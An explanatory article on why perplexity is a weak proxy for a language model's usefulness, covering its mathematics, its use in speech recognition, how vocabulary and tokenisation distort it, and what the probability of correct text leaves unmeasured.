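# Why perplexity is a weak proxy for the usefulness of a language model, and the ranking tests proposed instead

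## Language models, perplexity and word error rate

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text, usually by predicting each small unit from the units before it. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and it is low on a test text if the model gave high probability to the words the text contains. Speech recognition researchers introduced the measure in 1977, and it is still in daily use. In November 2026 OpenAI published the progress of its models since GPT-3.5 as a curve of log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers.

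But people want language models for tasks other than prediction, such as transcribing speech, translating, answering questions and writing code. These are called downstream tasks, and perplexity serves as a proxy for success at them. Researchers have long disputed how good a proxy it is. In 1997 the speech researcher Joerg Ueberla complained in *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* that a model could have lower perplexity than its rival and still lead to worse transcripts. Ueberla said that perplexity remained in use because there was no better measure that the field accepted.

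### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" should get a higher probability than "refrigerator".

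To get from single tokens to a whole text, the model multiplies. The chain rule of probability allows this:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₘ are the m tokens of the text, and P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. The rule is exact, but models differ in how they estimate the factors on the right.

Most research on perplexity concerns three families of model. An n-gram model estimates the next token from only the last n − 1 tokens, using counts from a training text. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of recurrent neural network, processes tokens one by one and updates an internal state that carries information forward. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, computes each prediction from all the earlier tokens within a fixed window, using learned weights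 to set how much each token contributes.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate n-gram counting with 9,332 queries that people put to a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. In these queries, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so a bigram model (n = 2) gives "want" after "i" a probability of 827/2,533, or about 0.33.

### Perplexity and pretraining loss

To score a model on a test text, take the probability that it gave to each token that really came next, take the negative logarithm of each, and average. The result is the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

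loss = −(1/m) × [ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

perplexity = exp(loss) = P(t₁, …, tₘ)^(−1/m)

Lower is better for both. The restaurant model supplies the numbers for a calculation by hand. Take the four-word query "i want english food", with each word as one token:

| Word | Probability given the word before | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 1.39 |
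| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column adds up to 10.00. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.50, and the exponential of 2.50 is the perplexity, 12.2. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same perplexity, since their product is about 0.000045 and the fourth root of its inverse is 12.2.

More than two thirds of the total comes from the word "english", which followed "want" only once in 927 times. Rare words weigh heavily in an average of logarithms. Had "english" never followed "want" in the training queries, its probability would have been zero and the perplexity infinite. Builders of n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which shifts a little probability from frequent sequences to unseen ones.

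Perplexity also depends on which tokens are counted. Jurafsky and Martin count the end of the sentence as a token, which the model predicts after "food" with probability 0.68. With five tokens instead of four, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity 8.0 for the same model and query. The choice of tokeniser also changes the perplexity, so two perplexities are directly comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

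The base of the logarithm changes the units of the loss but not the perplexity. Common machine learning software uses natural logarithms because they are faster to compute, according to The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, while information theorists usually use base 2, which gives the loss in bits. A loss of 2.50 in natural units is 3.61 bits, and both e^2.50 and 2^3.61 give a perplexity of 12.2.

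Pretraining loss is the same average for a large model that has so far been trained only to predict text. Papers also call it log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. The test text must be held-out, meaning absent from the training data, because a model gets an artificially low score on sentences it has already seen. Developers then train this base model further, by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, to follow requests and solve problems. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

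### An effective number of choices

A perplexity of 12.2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it faced 12.2 equally likely words at each step. This interpretation comes from the uniform case. If a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary probability 1/V at every position, then every token of any text has a loss of ln V, so the average loss is also ln V and the perplexity is exactly V.

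Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a toy language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A uniform model has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although any of the three words can still come next at every step.

In real tasks too, a much larger vocabulary can come with only a slightly higher perplexity. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a list of speech recognition tasks, includes strings of spoken digits with a vocabulary of 11 and a perplexity of 11, the value when every word is equally likely. It also includes air travel enquiries with a vocabulary of 1,800 words and a perplexity of only 12, so the next word is hardly more uncertain in the enquiries than in the digit strings.

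Using more context lowers a model's perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, had a perplexity of 962. The bigram model, which uses one previous word, had a perplexity of 170, and the trigram model, which uses two, had a perplexity of 109.

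The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches only if it gives every token of the text probability 1. English is not that predictable, and the lowest perplexity a model could achieve on it is unknown. A single perplexity is therefore little help in judging how much a model could still improve, though it is useful for comparisons.

### From task difficulty to model score

Perplexity was introduced to compare the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. Some early recognisers worked within a fixed grammar that allowed only certain words at each point. In a 1977 abstract, Frederick Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor branching factor, the number of words the grammar allows next, adequately measures the difficulty of such a task. They proposed perplexity instead. Two of the tasks in their table have almost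 the same vocabulary size, 1,000 words for an IBM task and 1,011 for one from Carnegie Mellon, but the first has a perplexity of 21.11 and the second 6.41. They also wrote that perplexity "has certain weaknesses".

The same formula can rank models if they are all scored on the same text. In 1992 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, suggested that the whole field do this with one public collection of printed English, the Brown Corpus. Their own trigram model needed 1.75 bits per character, and they hoped that others would steadily lower the figure. By the time Ueberla wrote, researchers were using perplexity to judge the difficulty of tasks, to choose between language models, and to tune the settings of a single model.

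### How a speech recogniser uses a language model

A speech recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model gives P(A | W), the probability of the recorded sound A if the speaker said the words W. The language model gives P(W), the probability of those words without using the recording. In Jelinek's formulation, the recogniser looks for the word sequence with the highest product of these two probabilities.

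Working systems add logarithms instead of multiplying, and they put a weight C on the language score:

total score = log P(A | W) + C × log P(W)

The weight partly corrects for the quite different ranges of the two models' numbers. In a comment under Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, Vincent Vanhoucke gives 12 to 16 as typical values; the post's author had seen values as high as about 30. Systems usually also subtract a small penalty for each word, which the simple form above leaves out.

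Jurafsky and Martin offer a pair of sound-alikes: "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". Suppose the speaker said the first, but the sound happens to fit the second slightly better. With invented but plausible log scores, the choice goes like this:

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Total with C = 1 | Total with C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will be back soonish | −1,210 | −20 | −1,230 | −1,450 |
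| I will be bassoon dish | −1,190 | −26 | −1,216 | −1,502 |

The recogniser outputs the sentence with the higher total score. The acoustic model scores the bassoon sentence 20 units higher, while the language model scores the sensible sentence 6 units higher, so without the weight the recogniser outputs the bassoon sentence. A weight of 12 increases the language model's 6-unit difference to 72, and the recogniser outputs the sensible sentence instead.

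Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for a transcript. A program aligns the transcript with the correct one so that they differ as little as possible. It then counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word), and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "I will be back soonish" and the transcript reads "will be a bassoon dish", there is one deletion ("I"), one insertion ("a") and two substitutions. The correct transcript has five words, so these four errors give a WER of 80%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

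### Why perplexity is popular, and what a proxy has to do

The surest way to judge a language model is to put it into an application and measure how well the application performs, which Jurafsky and Martin call extrinsic evaluation. For speech recognition, that means running the recogniser over the whole test set once for each candidate language model. Models that answer questions are often tested on multiple-choice benchmarks. The listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice, and the score is the share of questions it gets right.

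Perplexity takes much less work to measure than word error rate. It requires only one pass over text that the model has not seen, with no recordings or reference transcripts. Ueberla, though a critic of perplexity, wrote that full recognition experiments were so slow that they held back research.

Perplexity also varies smoothly, so it can show very small changes in a model. Suppose an improved model raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.20 to 0.24 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30. The benchmark score does not change, but the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.18. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models on one fixed set of held-out code. It reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, which are annual drops in perplexity of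 about 2% and 14%.

Developers also have the loss already, because pretraining minimises it. Minimising it brings the model's probabilities closer to those of real text, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Optimising directly for the downstream task was not an obvious alternative when n-gram models were dominant. According to *Refinement of a Structured Language Model*, all attempts to find an algorithm that would set a model's parameters to minimise word error rate had failed, and researchers instead evaluated models by how well they predicted test text.

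Perplexity clearly has some relation to usefulness. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, not how well it does tasks, but he finds its correlation with perceived real-world performance fascinating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is highly useful, but objects that it misses everything that happens after pretraining and that scores from different model families are hard to compare.

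However, a correlation across very different models is a fairly easy test. A trigram model with a perplexity of 109 will almost certainly beat a unigram model with a perplexity of 962 at any task. Researchers usually have to choose between much more similar models. For that purpose, the proxy only has to put the models in the same order as the downstream task does, not predict the error rate itself. If three language models have perplexities of 60, 80 and 100 and lead to word error rates of 7%, 6% and 9%, perplexity orders two of the three pairs correctly, but a researcher who picks the model with the lowest perplexity gets the second-best recogniser.

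One reason to expect such reversals is that perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct text, whereas a recogniser has to tell that text apart from the alternatives that the acoustic model suggests (*Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2006). Experiments are needed to find out how often the model with lower perplexity on the same text also does better at the task.

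## How the vocabulary and the tokeniser change perplexity

The perplexities of two models are directly comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and often they do not. A developer can change a model's perplexity by changing the list of tokens, or the number of tokens the tokeniser splits a text into, without teaching the model anything about the language.

### Words that never occur in the text

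Suppose that a developer adds a list of words to a model's vocabulary, and that none of them occurs in the test text. The enlarged model gives the new words a combined probability e at every step. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so if nothing else about the model changes, each old word now gets 1 − e times its former probability. Over a text of m tokens:

new perplexity = [(1 − e)^m × P(t₁, …, tₘ)]^(−1/m) = old perplexity / (1 − e)

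If words added to the vocabulary take a share e of each existing word's probability, the perplexity on the same text is divided by 1 − e. A perplexity of 100 becomes 105.3 when e is 5% and 125 when e is 20%. When e varies from step to step, the divisor is the geometric mean of the values of 1 − e.

The ratio between the probabilities of any two old words stays the same, so a speech recogniser choosing between two equally long transcripts made of old words makes the same choice as before. A longer transcript has its probability multiplied by an extra factor of 1 − e for each additional word, but the recogniser's word penalty can offset that. Perplexity can therefore get worse without any change in the transcripts. This is relevant to an experiment with English and Spanish vocabularies, described later with the ranking tests.

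### Unknown words

A smaller vocabulary can also lower perplexity without improving the model. A word-level model gives zero probability to any test word outside its vocabulary, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. Builders of such models usually replace all these words with one unknown-word token, which the model learns to predict like any other. This token is easy to predict because it stands for so many words. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which the token would replace every word, the model would predict it almost perfectly, and the perplexity would be close to its minimum. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) notes that replacing more words artificially improves perplexity but makes the model less useful.

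The usual correction divides the probability of the unknown-word token equally among the words it stands for. If there are R such words, this adds ln R to the loss wherever the token occurs. If the token makes up a share u of the test text, then:

corrected perplexity = original perplexity × R^u

In the 2019 thesis's example, the test corpus contains 1,000 different words and the vocabulary covers 400 of them, so R, the number of words missing from the vocabulary, is 600. If one token in ten is unknown, the correction multiplies perplexity by 600^0.1, or 1.90, and a perplexity of 80 becomes 152. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating text generation, uses the same correction to compare models with different vocabularies.

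The correction works only if the combined list of known and rare words is the same for both models. The length of the list also affects the result. With 1,200 rare words instead of 600, the corrected perplexity would be 163. The correction also treats all rare words as equally likely, although some are much more common than others. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (2017) uses a related technique that mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the full vocabulary, so that no word gets a probability of zero.

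The size of the distortion depends on how many words are unknown. Ueberla's thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, discusses a model with a vocabulary of roughly 293,000 words. Only about 1% of the test words were unknown, and these contributed about 5% of the total entropy. In Ueberla's own test text, about 14% of the words were unknown, and under one way of modelling them they accounted for about 51% of the perplexity. Researchers therefore commonly report the share of unknown words next to the perplexity, as *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) notes.

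In *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020) used language models to predict how long people look at each word of a newspaper editorial. Their bigram model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small newspaper corpus, had a perplexity of 217 on the editorials. A bigram model trained on the much larger One Billion Word Benchmark had a worse perplexity of 291 but improved the predictions of reading time more than five times as much. Hao and colleagues attribute the low perplexities of the Penn Treebank models to their small vocabulary and to the training and test texts both coming from newspapers.

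XLNet, a pre-trained transformer, had the highest perplexity in the study, 489, yet it predicted reading times better than every model except GPT-2. Vocabulary may not fully explain this high perplexity, since XLNet learned to predict words in random order rather than from left to right.

### The unit of counting

Most current models avoid unknown words by using subword tokens. A tokeniser such as byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. It can split text into single bytes if necessary, so the model can score any text. But perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokeniser produces for a given text.

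Take a text of 100 words to which a model gives a total negative log-probability of 400 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). The perplexity depends on what the 400 is divided by:

| Unit | Number of units | Loss per unit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100 | 4.00 | 54.6 |
| Subword token | 130 | 3.08 | 21.7 |
| Character | 550 | 0.73 | 2.07 |

The text has the same probability in all three rows. Because the total is the same, converting from one unit to another is simple. If a text has nₐ units of one kind and n_b of another, then nₐ × ln PPLₐ = n_b × ln PPL_b, where PPL stands for perplexity, and so:

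PPL_b = PPLₐ^(nₐ/n_b)

For example, 54.6^(100/130) is 21.7. *Revisiting Syllables in Language Modelling and their Application on Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) uses this formula to compare models built on characters, syllables and other units, but adds 1 to both counts for the end of the sequence. The extra unit hardly matters in a long text, but it mattered in the four-word restaurant query. The speech recognition experiments include a similar case with the model Qwen2.

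It is easy to forget to count spaces when converting bits per character into word perplexity. The Gradient describes how Alex Graves did the conversion by raising 2 to the power of bits per character times the average word length, which was 5.6 characters in that dataset. In the text above, the model needs 1.05 bits per character and words average 5.5 characters including spaces, which gives the correct perplexity of 54.6. Leaving out the 99 spaces lowers the average to 4.51 characters and the perplexity to 26.6, less than half the correct value.

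Differences in token counts can also reverse a comparison. Suppose model A splits a text into 120 tokens and has a total loss of 410 nats, while model B splits the same text into 150 tokens and has a total loss of 430 nats. A's perplexity per token is 30.5 and B's is 17.6, so B looks far better even though A gave the text a higher probability. The same problem underlies a dispute about OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokenisers, discussed later with the comparisons across models.

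### Repairs and their limits

Mielke's *Fair comparisons for generative language models* describes a paper that said its results could not be compared with earlier ones because the segmentation differed. Mielke proposes comparing the total number of bits each model needs for the same text. Dividing both totals by the same count does not change the models' ranking.

One such count is the number of words. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, divided the total by the number of words separated by spaces, whatever tokens the model used. This makes the results easy to compare with older word-level results, but it requires a definition of a word, and spaces do not mark words in Chinese. It is also unsuitable for comparing languages. Botha (2014), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*, gives the example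 of "Regenschirmherstellergewerkschaft", which a German model has to predict as a single word but which takes four words in English ("umbrella manufacturers trade union").

Bits per byte, the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, avoids the need to define a word. On a text of 550 one-byte characters, models A and B above score 1.08 and 1.13, so A correctly ranks ahead. *Perplexity gap analysis*, from the documentation of Marin, a project that trains language models, describes the procedure in current use. Each model tokenises the same documents in its own way, and the software maps the token losses back onto the bytes of the document. Researchers can then see which kinds of text one model predicts less well than another. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* also attempts to normalise perplexity and reports results for 19 models.

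Bits per byte still requires the same text for both models. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) argue that a translation with the same meaning is not enough, because perplexity and bits per character measure information in the statistical sense, which depends on wording as well as meaning. Two paraphrases in one language can have quite different probabilities, so a worse score on a Basque translation than on the English sentence does not show that the model is worse at Basque.

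The cleanest fix is to train both models with the same tokeniser, which is possible in a controlled experiment but not for models already released by others. For those, *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) converts a model from one BPE vocabulary to another through bytes. The conversion takes a lot of computation. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) points out that a full distribution over the new vocabulary requires computing between 30,000 and 250,000 probabilities for each token in the text, and that errors in approximate byte probabilities add up.

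### One text, many tokenisations

Even bits per byte is usually an approximation, because it counts only the probability of the tokeniser's standard token sequence for each text, and other sequences spell the same text. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab", in which the word "cab" has four tokenisations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. With GPT-2's vocabulary, "Hello, world" has 78. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

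A model trained only on standard tokenisations still gives some probability to the others, because the final step of a neural language model (the softmax) cannot output an exact zero. The true probability of a text S is the sum over all its tokenisations T, which statisticians call marginalising:

P(S) = Σ P(T), over every T that spells S

No term in the sum is negative, so the standard tokenisation alone can only understate the probability of the text and overstate its perplexity.

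For a long text, the sum has too many terms to compute in full, so Cao and Rimell estimated it by importance sampling. They drew 128 tokenisations of each document from a probabilistic tokeniser, divided the language model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and averaged the results. They also tried variants that always included the standard tokenisation or took the most probable ones. On German web text, plain sampling produced a perplexity of about 207, worse than the 194 from the standard tokenisation alone, because the samples had missed the tokenisations that contributed most to the sum. Chirkova and colleagues used the language model itself to choose likely tokenisations block by block, which works with any tokeniser.

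In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) instead went through the text byte by byte and kept only the K most probable groups of tokenisations at each point.

The three studies report their results in different units. Converting them all to the percentage fall in loss makes them easier to compare:

| Model and test text | Standard tokenisation | Estimated sum | Fall in loss |
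|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, news | 22.62 (perplexity per word) | 22.56 | 0.1% |
| Transformer-XL, scientific abstracts | 179.20 (perplexity per word) | 175.87 | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 (bits per character) | 0.939 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.023 (bits per character) | 1.003 | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 0.66 (bits per byte) | 0.53 | 19% |

The first two rows come from Cao and Rimell, whose model was trained on news. Their largest fall in perplexity was 1.9%, on scientific abstracts. Chirkova and colleagues found that the fall was usually below 0.5%, but it was larger for speeches, Twitter posts and Basque. Long and rare words seem partly responsible. In Wikipedia text, about 90% of the blocks (roughly, words) had a probability above 0.999 of getting their standard tokenisation, but words like "temnospondyls" often did not.

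The result for Llama is hard to reconcile with the rest. Vieira and colleagues say this is because the models give non-negligible probability to other tokenisations, and the most likely one is often not the standard one. But they used only the first 4,000 bytes of the test set, well under a thousand words. The estimate also barely changed between K = 2 and K = 128, so a few tokenisations account for nearly all the gain. It would be unwise to assume a 19% gap for other texts.

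Summing over tokenisations did not change the order of the models in either study that compared several on the same text. All four models that Vieira and colleagues tested improved by similar proportions. BLOOM beat GPT-2 on tweets, news and speeches by about 0.09 to 0.17 bits per character, while the largest correction on those texts was 0.03. For most comparisons, then, dividing by the right unit matters much more than this correction.

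### Byte probabilities from token models

Since 2025 several groups have worked on turning a trained token model into a byte model. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a method that needs little compute. It calculates the probability of a token's first byte by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with that byte. For each later byte, it keeps only the tokens that match the text so far and adds up their probabilities in the same way. The result is exact for the first byte of each token but approximate for later ones, because a shorter token followed by another could spell the same bytes.

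An exact conversion has to include those alternatives, and there are many. GPT-2 has 36,608 token sequences that contain the unfinished string "Hello, worl" and end as soon as they have covered it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents an exact method for BPE models, and *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the conversion from bytes to ordinary words and to the word units of the Penn Treebank. In the latter paper's tests, some models could not complete all the paragraphs at the strictest accuracy settings. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that an exact byte-level evaluation of 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a standard evaluation.

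*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) is about ruling out non-standard tokenisations instead of adding up their probabilities. If a model gives all its probability to standard tokenisations, scoring only the standard tokenisation of a text gives the text's exact probability.

### Where a word ends

A further error affects the probability of single words. In GPT-2 and many other models, a token includes the space before a word but not the space after it, so the token for "mat" is also the first token of "matron". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use this to prove that word probabilities can add up to more than 1. For example, if a model is certain that the next token is "mat" and that "ron" follows it, multiplying token probabilities gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1.

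Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(new word starts after it) / P(new word starts before it)

Each probability is conditional on the preceding text, and the end of the text counts as the start of a new word. If the token "mat" has probability 0.010, and the probability that a new word starts is 0.98 just before "mat" and 0.30 just after it (the rest goes to continuations such as "ron"), then the corrected probability of the word "mat" is 0.010 × 0.30 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0031, less than a third of the uncorrected one.

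Over a whole text, these corrections almost cancel out. The denominator for each word is the numerator for the word before, so only the boundary at the end of the text remains, apart from some special handling of the first word. A probability of 0.5 for that boundary adds 0.69 nats to the 100-word text above and raises its perplexity from 54.6 to 55.0. Oh and Schuler therefore say that perplexity changes only minimally.

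The correction matters more for studies that use the probabilities of individual words, such as those that predict reading times. Pimentel and Meister found that it improved these predictions slightly but consistently across four datasets, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them worse. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two teams used different statistical models.

A similar problem arises when a test splits a text into a prompt and a continuation. Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model gave "one" a probability of 0.98. When they moved the space before "one" into the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005, because standard tokenisations almost never separate a space from the word that follows it. This problem can affect any test that compares the probabilities of possible next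 words.

These repairs let researchers compare two models on the same text in the same unit, but the score still doesn't measure how much probability a model gives to wrong sentences. If two models each have a total loss of 400 nats on the 100-word text, they tie on word perplexity and on bits per byte, even if one gives wrong sentences much more probability than the other does.

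## What the probability of correct text leaves unmeasured

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model assigns to each token that occurs in the test text. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the other 49,999 probabilities in each prediction could swap values in any way without changing the score.

### Equal perplexity, opposite choices

Take the two sound-alikes from the speech recognition example. The speaker said "I will be back soonish", which is the gold sentence, and "I will be bassoon dish" is a wrong candidate, or distractor. Suppose that models X and Y give them these probabilities:

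| Model | Gold sentence | Distractor | Perplexity on the gold sentence | More probable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 15.8 | gold |
| Y | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 15.8 | distractor |

If the recording fits both sentences equally well, a recogniser using model X outputs the gold sentence and one using model Y outputs the distractor. The two models have the same perplexity because the calculation doesn't use the distractor's probability.

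Multiple-choice tests work similarly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong answers, but wrong if all of it is on one of them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give this example in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks by calculating, for each question, how closely a model's score followed the computation used to train it.

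On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Among models that gave the correct answer the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers both usually rose with more training computation, perhaps because a better model learns what any answer to such a question looks like.

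### The indirect penalty for wrong text

A good reply to the example of X and Y is that a model's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1, so any probability it gives to wrong text leaves less for correct text. On a large enough test set, this should raise the perplexity.

The reply has an exact form. Let P(x) be the true probability of a text x, meaning how often people produce it, and let Q(x) be the model's probability. The model's expected loss on a text is then:

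−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the language, which is the same for every model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is never negative and is zero only if Q equals P, so no model can have a lower expected loss than the true distribution. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that, with the same test text and tokenisation, differences in log-perplexity reflect only differences in KL divergence.

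But every term in the KL divergence is multiplied by P(x), which is zero for a text that nobody would write, so such a text adds nothing directly. The divergence depends on how much probability is missing from real text, regardless of where it went. If the extra 10⁻⁵ that model Y gives its distractor comes proportionally from all other sentences, the log-probability of each falls by about 0.00001 nats, which is far too little to measure.

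Some uses of a model depend on these improbable texts. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) discusses a way to use a model's probabilities to determine whether one sentence implies another. The method needs the probability of a sentence followed by an exact copy of itself, which is very rare in real text. A poor estimate of that probability hardly changes the KL divergence, so training does little to correct it.

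The loss also encourages models to put some probability on wrong text, because it grows without limit as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that models therefore give some probability to unexpected words in every context, unless they can identify which words are impossible.

It is hard to check how far real models do this, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences. Even the entropy of English is uncertain. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates it at about 0.71 bits per byte for its test text, but this is the lowest loss of any model in the study, so the true entropy may be lower.

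In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used models trained on natural text as artificial languages, because they could calculate the sentence probabilities exactly. They then trained new LSTMs and transformers on text those models generated. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences from the artificial language, especially rare ones, and tended to overestimate the probability of ill-formed sentences, despite the indirect penalty for doing so.

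Missing knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. If all dates are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. Yet a model that generates a date from this distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example in a more general proof linking the rate at which a base model generates errors to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from invalid ones.

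### An average over real texts

The KL divergence is an average, so it does not show how the missing probability is distributed among the real texts. Suppose each question in a test has one correct answer. One model gives every correct answer a probability of 1/2. A second model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 90% of the questions and 1/1,024 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.693 nats per question. If each model generates one answer per question, the first gets 50% right and the second gets 90% right. If each generates ten answers and a checker picks out any correct one, the first succeeds on 99.9% of the questions and the second on 90.1%.

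Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the best. For this method, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the share of responses, drawn from the true distribution, to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. The paper proves that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. In its experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence improved steadily during training while this measure sometimes got worse. The measure also predicted success better than the KL divergence when N was large.

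However, they also prove that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss suggests. The KL divergence of a whole sequence generally grows with its length, so a bound based on it would imply that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. In the graph task, coverage after training did not depend on length, so the loss made these models look worse than they were.

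### A model that produces noise 99% of the time

How much wrong text can a model generate before its perplexity suffers? Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) answered a version of this question for image models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let G be a good model and R a model that produces random noise. Build a mixture that uses G 1% of the time and R 99% of the time. For any text x:

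ln [0.01 × G(x) + 0.99 × R(x)] ≥ ln [0.01 × G(x)] = ln G(x) − ln 100

Suppose a mixture generates a document from a good model 1% of the time and noise the other 99%. Its loss on a whole document is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, higher than the good model's. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to no more than 20.09. Theis and colleagues note that even for small images of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 would go unnoticed.

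Replacing the noise with stored training images makes 99% of the output look real, and again raises the loss by at most 4.6 nats. A table of stored images alone would also produce convincing pictures, but its loss on new images would be very high.

Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture is less damaging in use than it sounds. When the task is to fill in missing pixels or classify an image, the mixture is conditioned on real data, which the noise model makes extremely improbable, so the good model dominates the predictions. The same applies to text. Suppose the good model's loss is 3 nats per token and the noise model picks evenly from 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8. After one typical token of real text, the good model has 96% of the weight in the next prediction, and after two it has more than 99.99%. Almost the whole penalty falls on the first token, so a user who began with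 a prompt would hardly notice the noise.

The noise also doesn't affect a choice between two plausible sentences, because the mixture multiplies both their probabilities by almost exactly 0.01 and so preserves their order. A model harms a speech recogniser when it gives its excess probability to the sentences that compete with the correct one.

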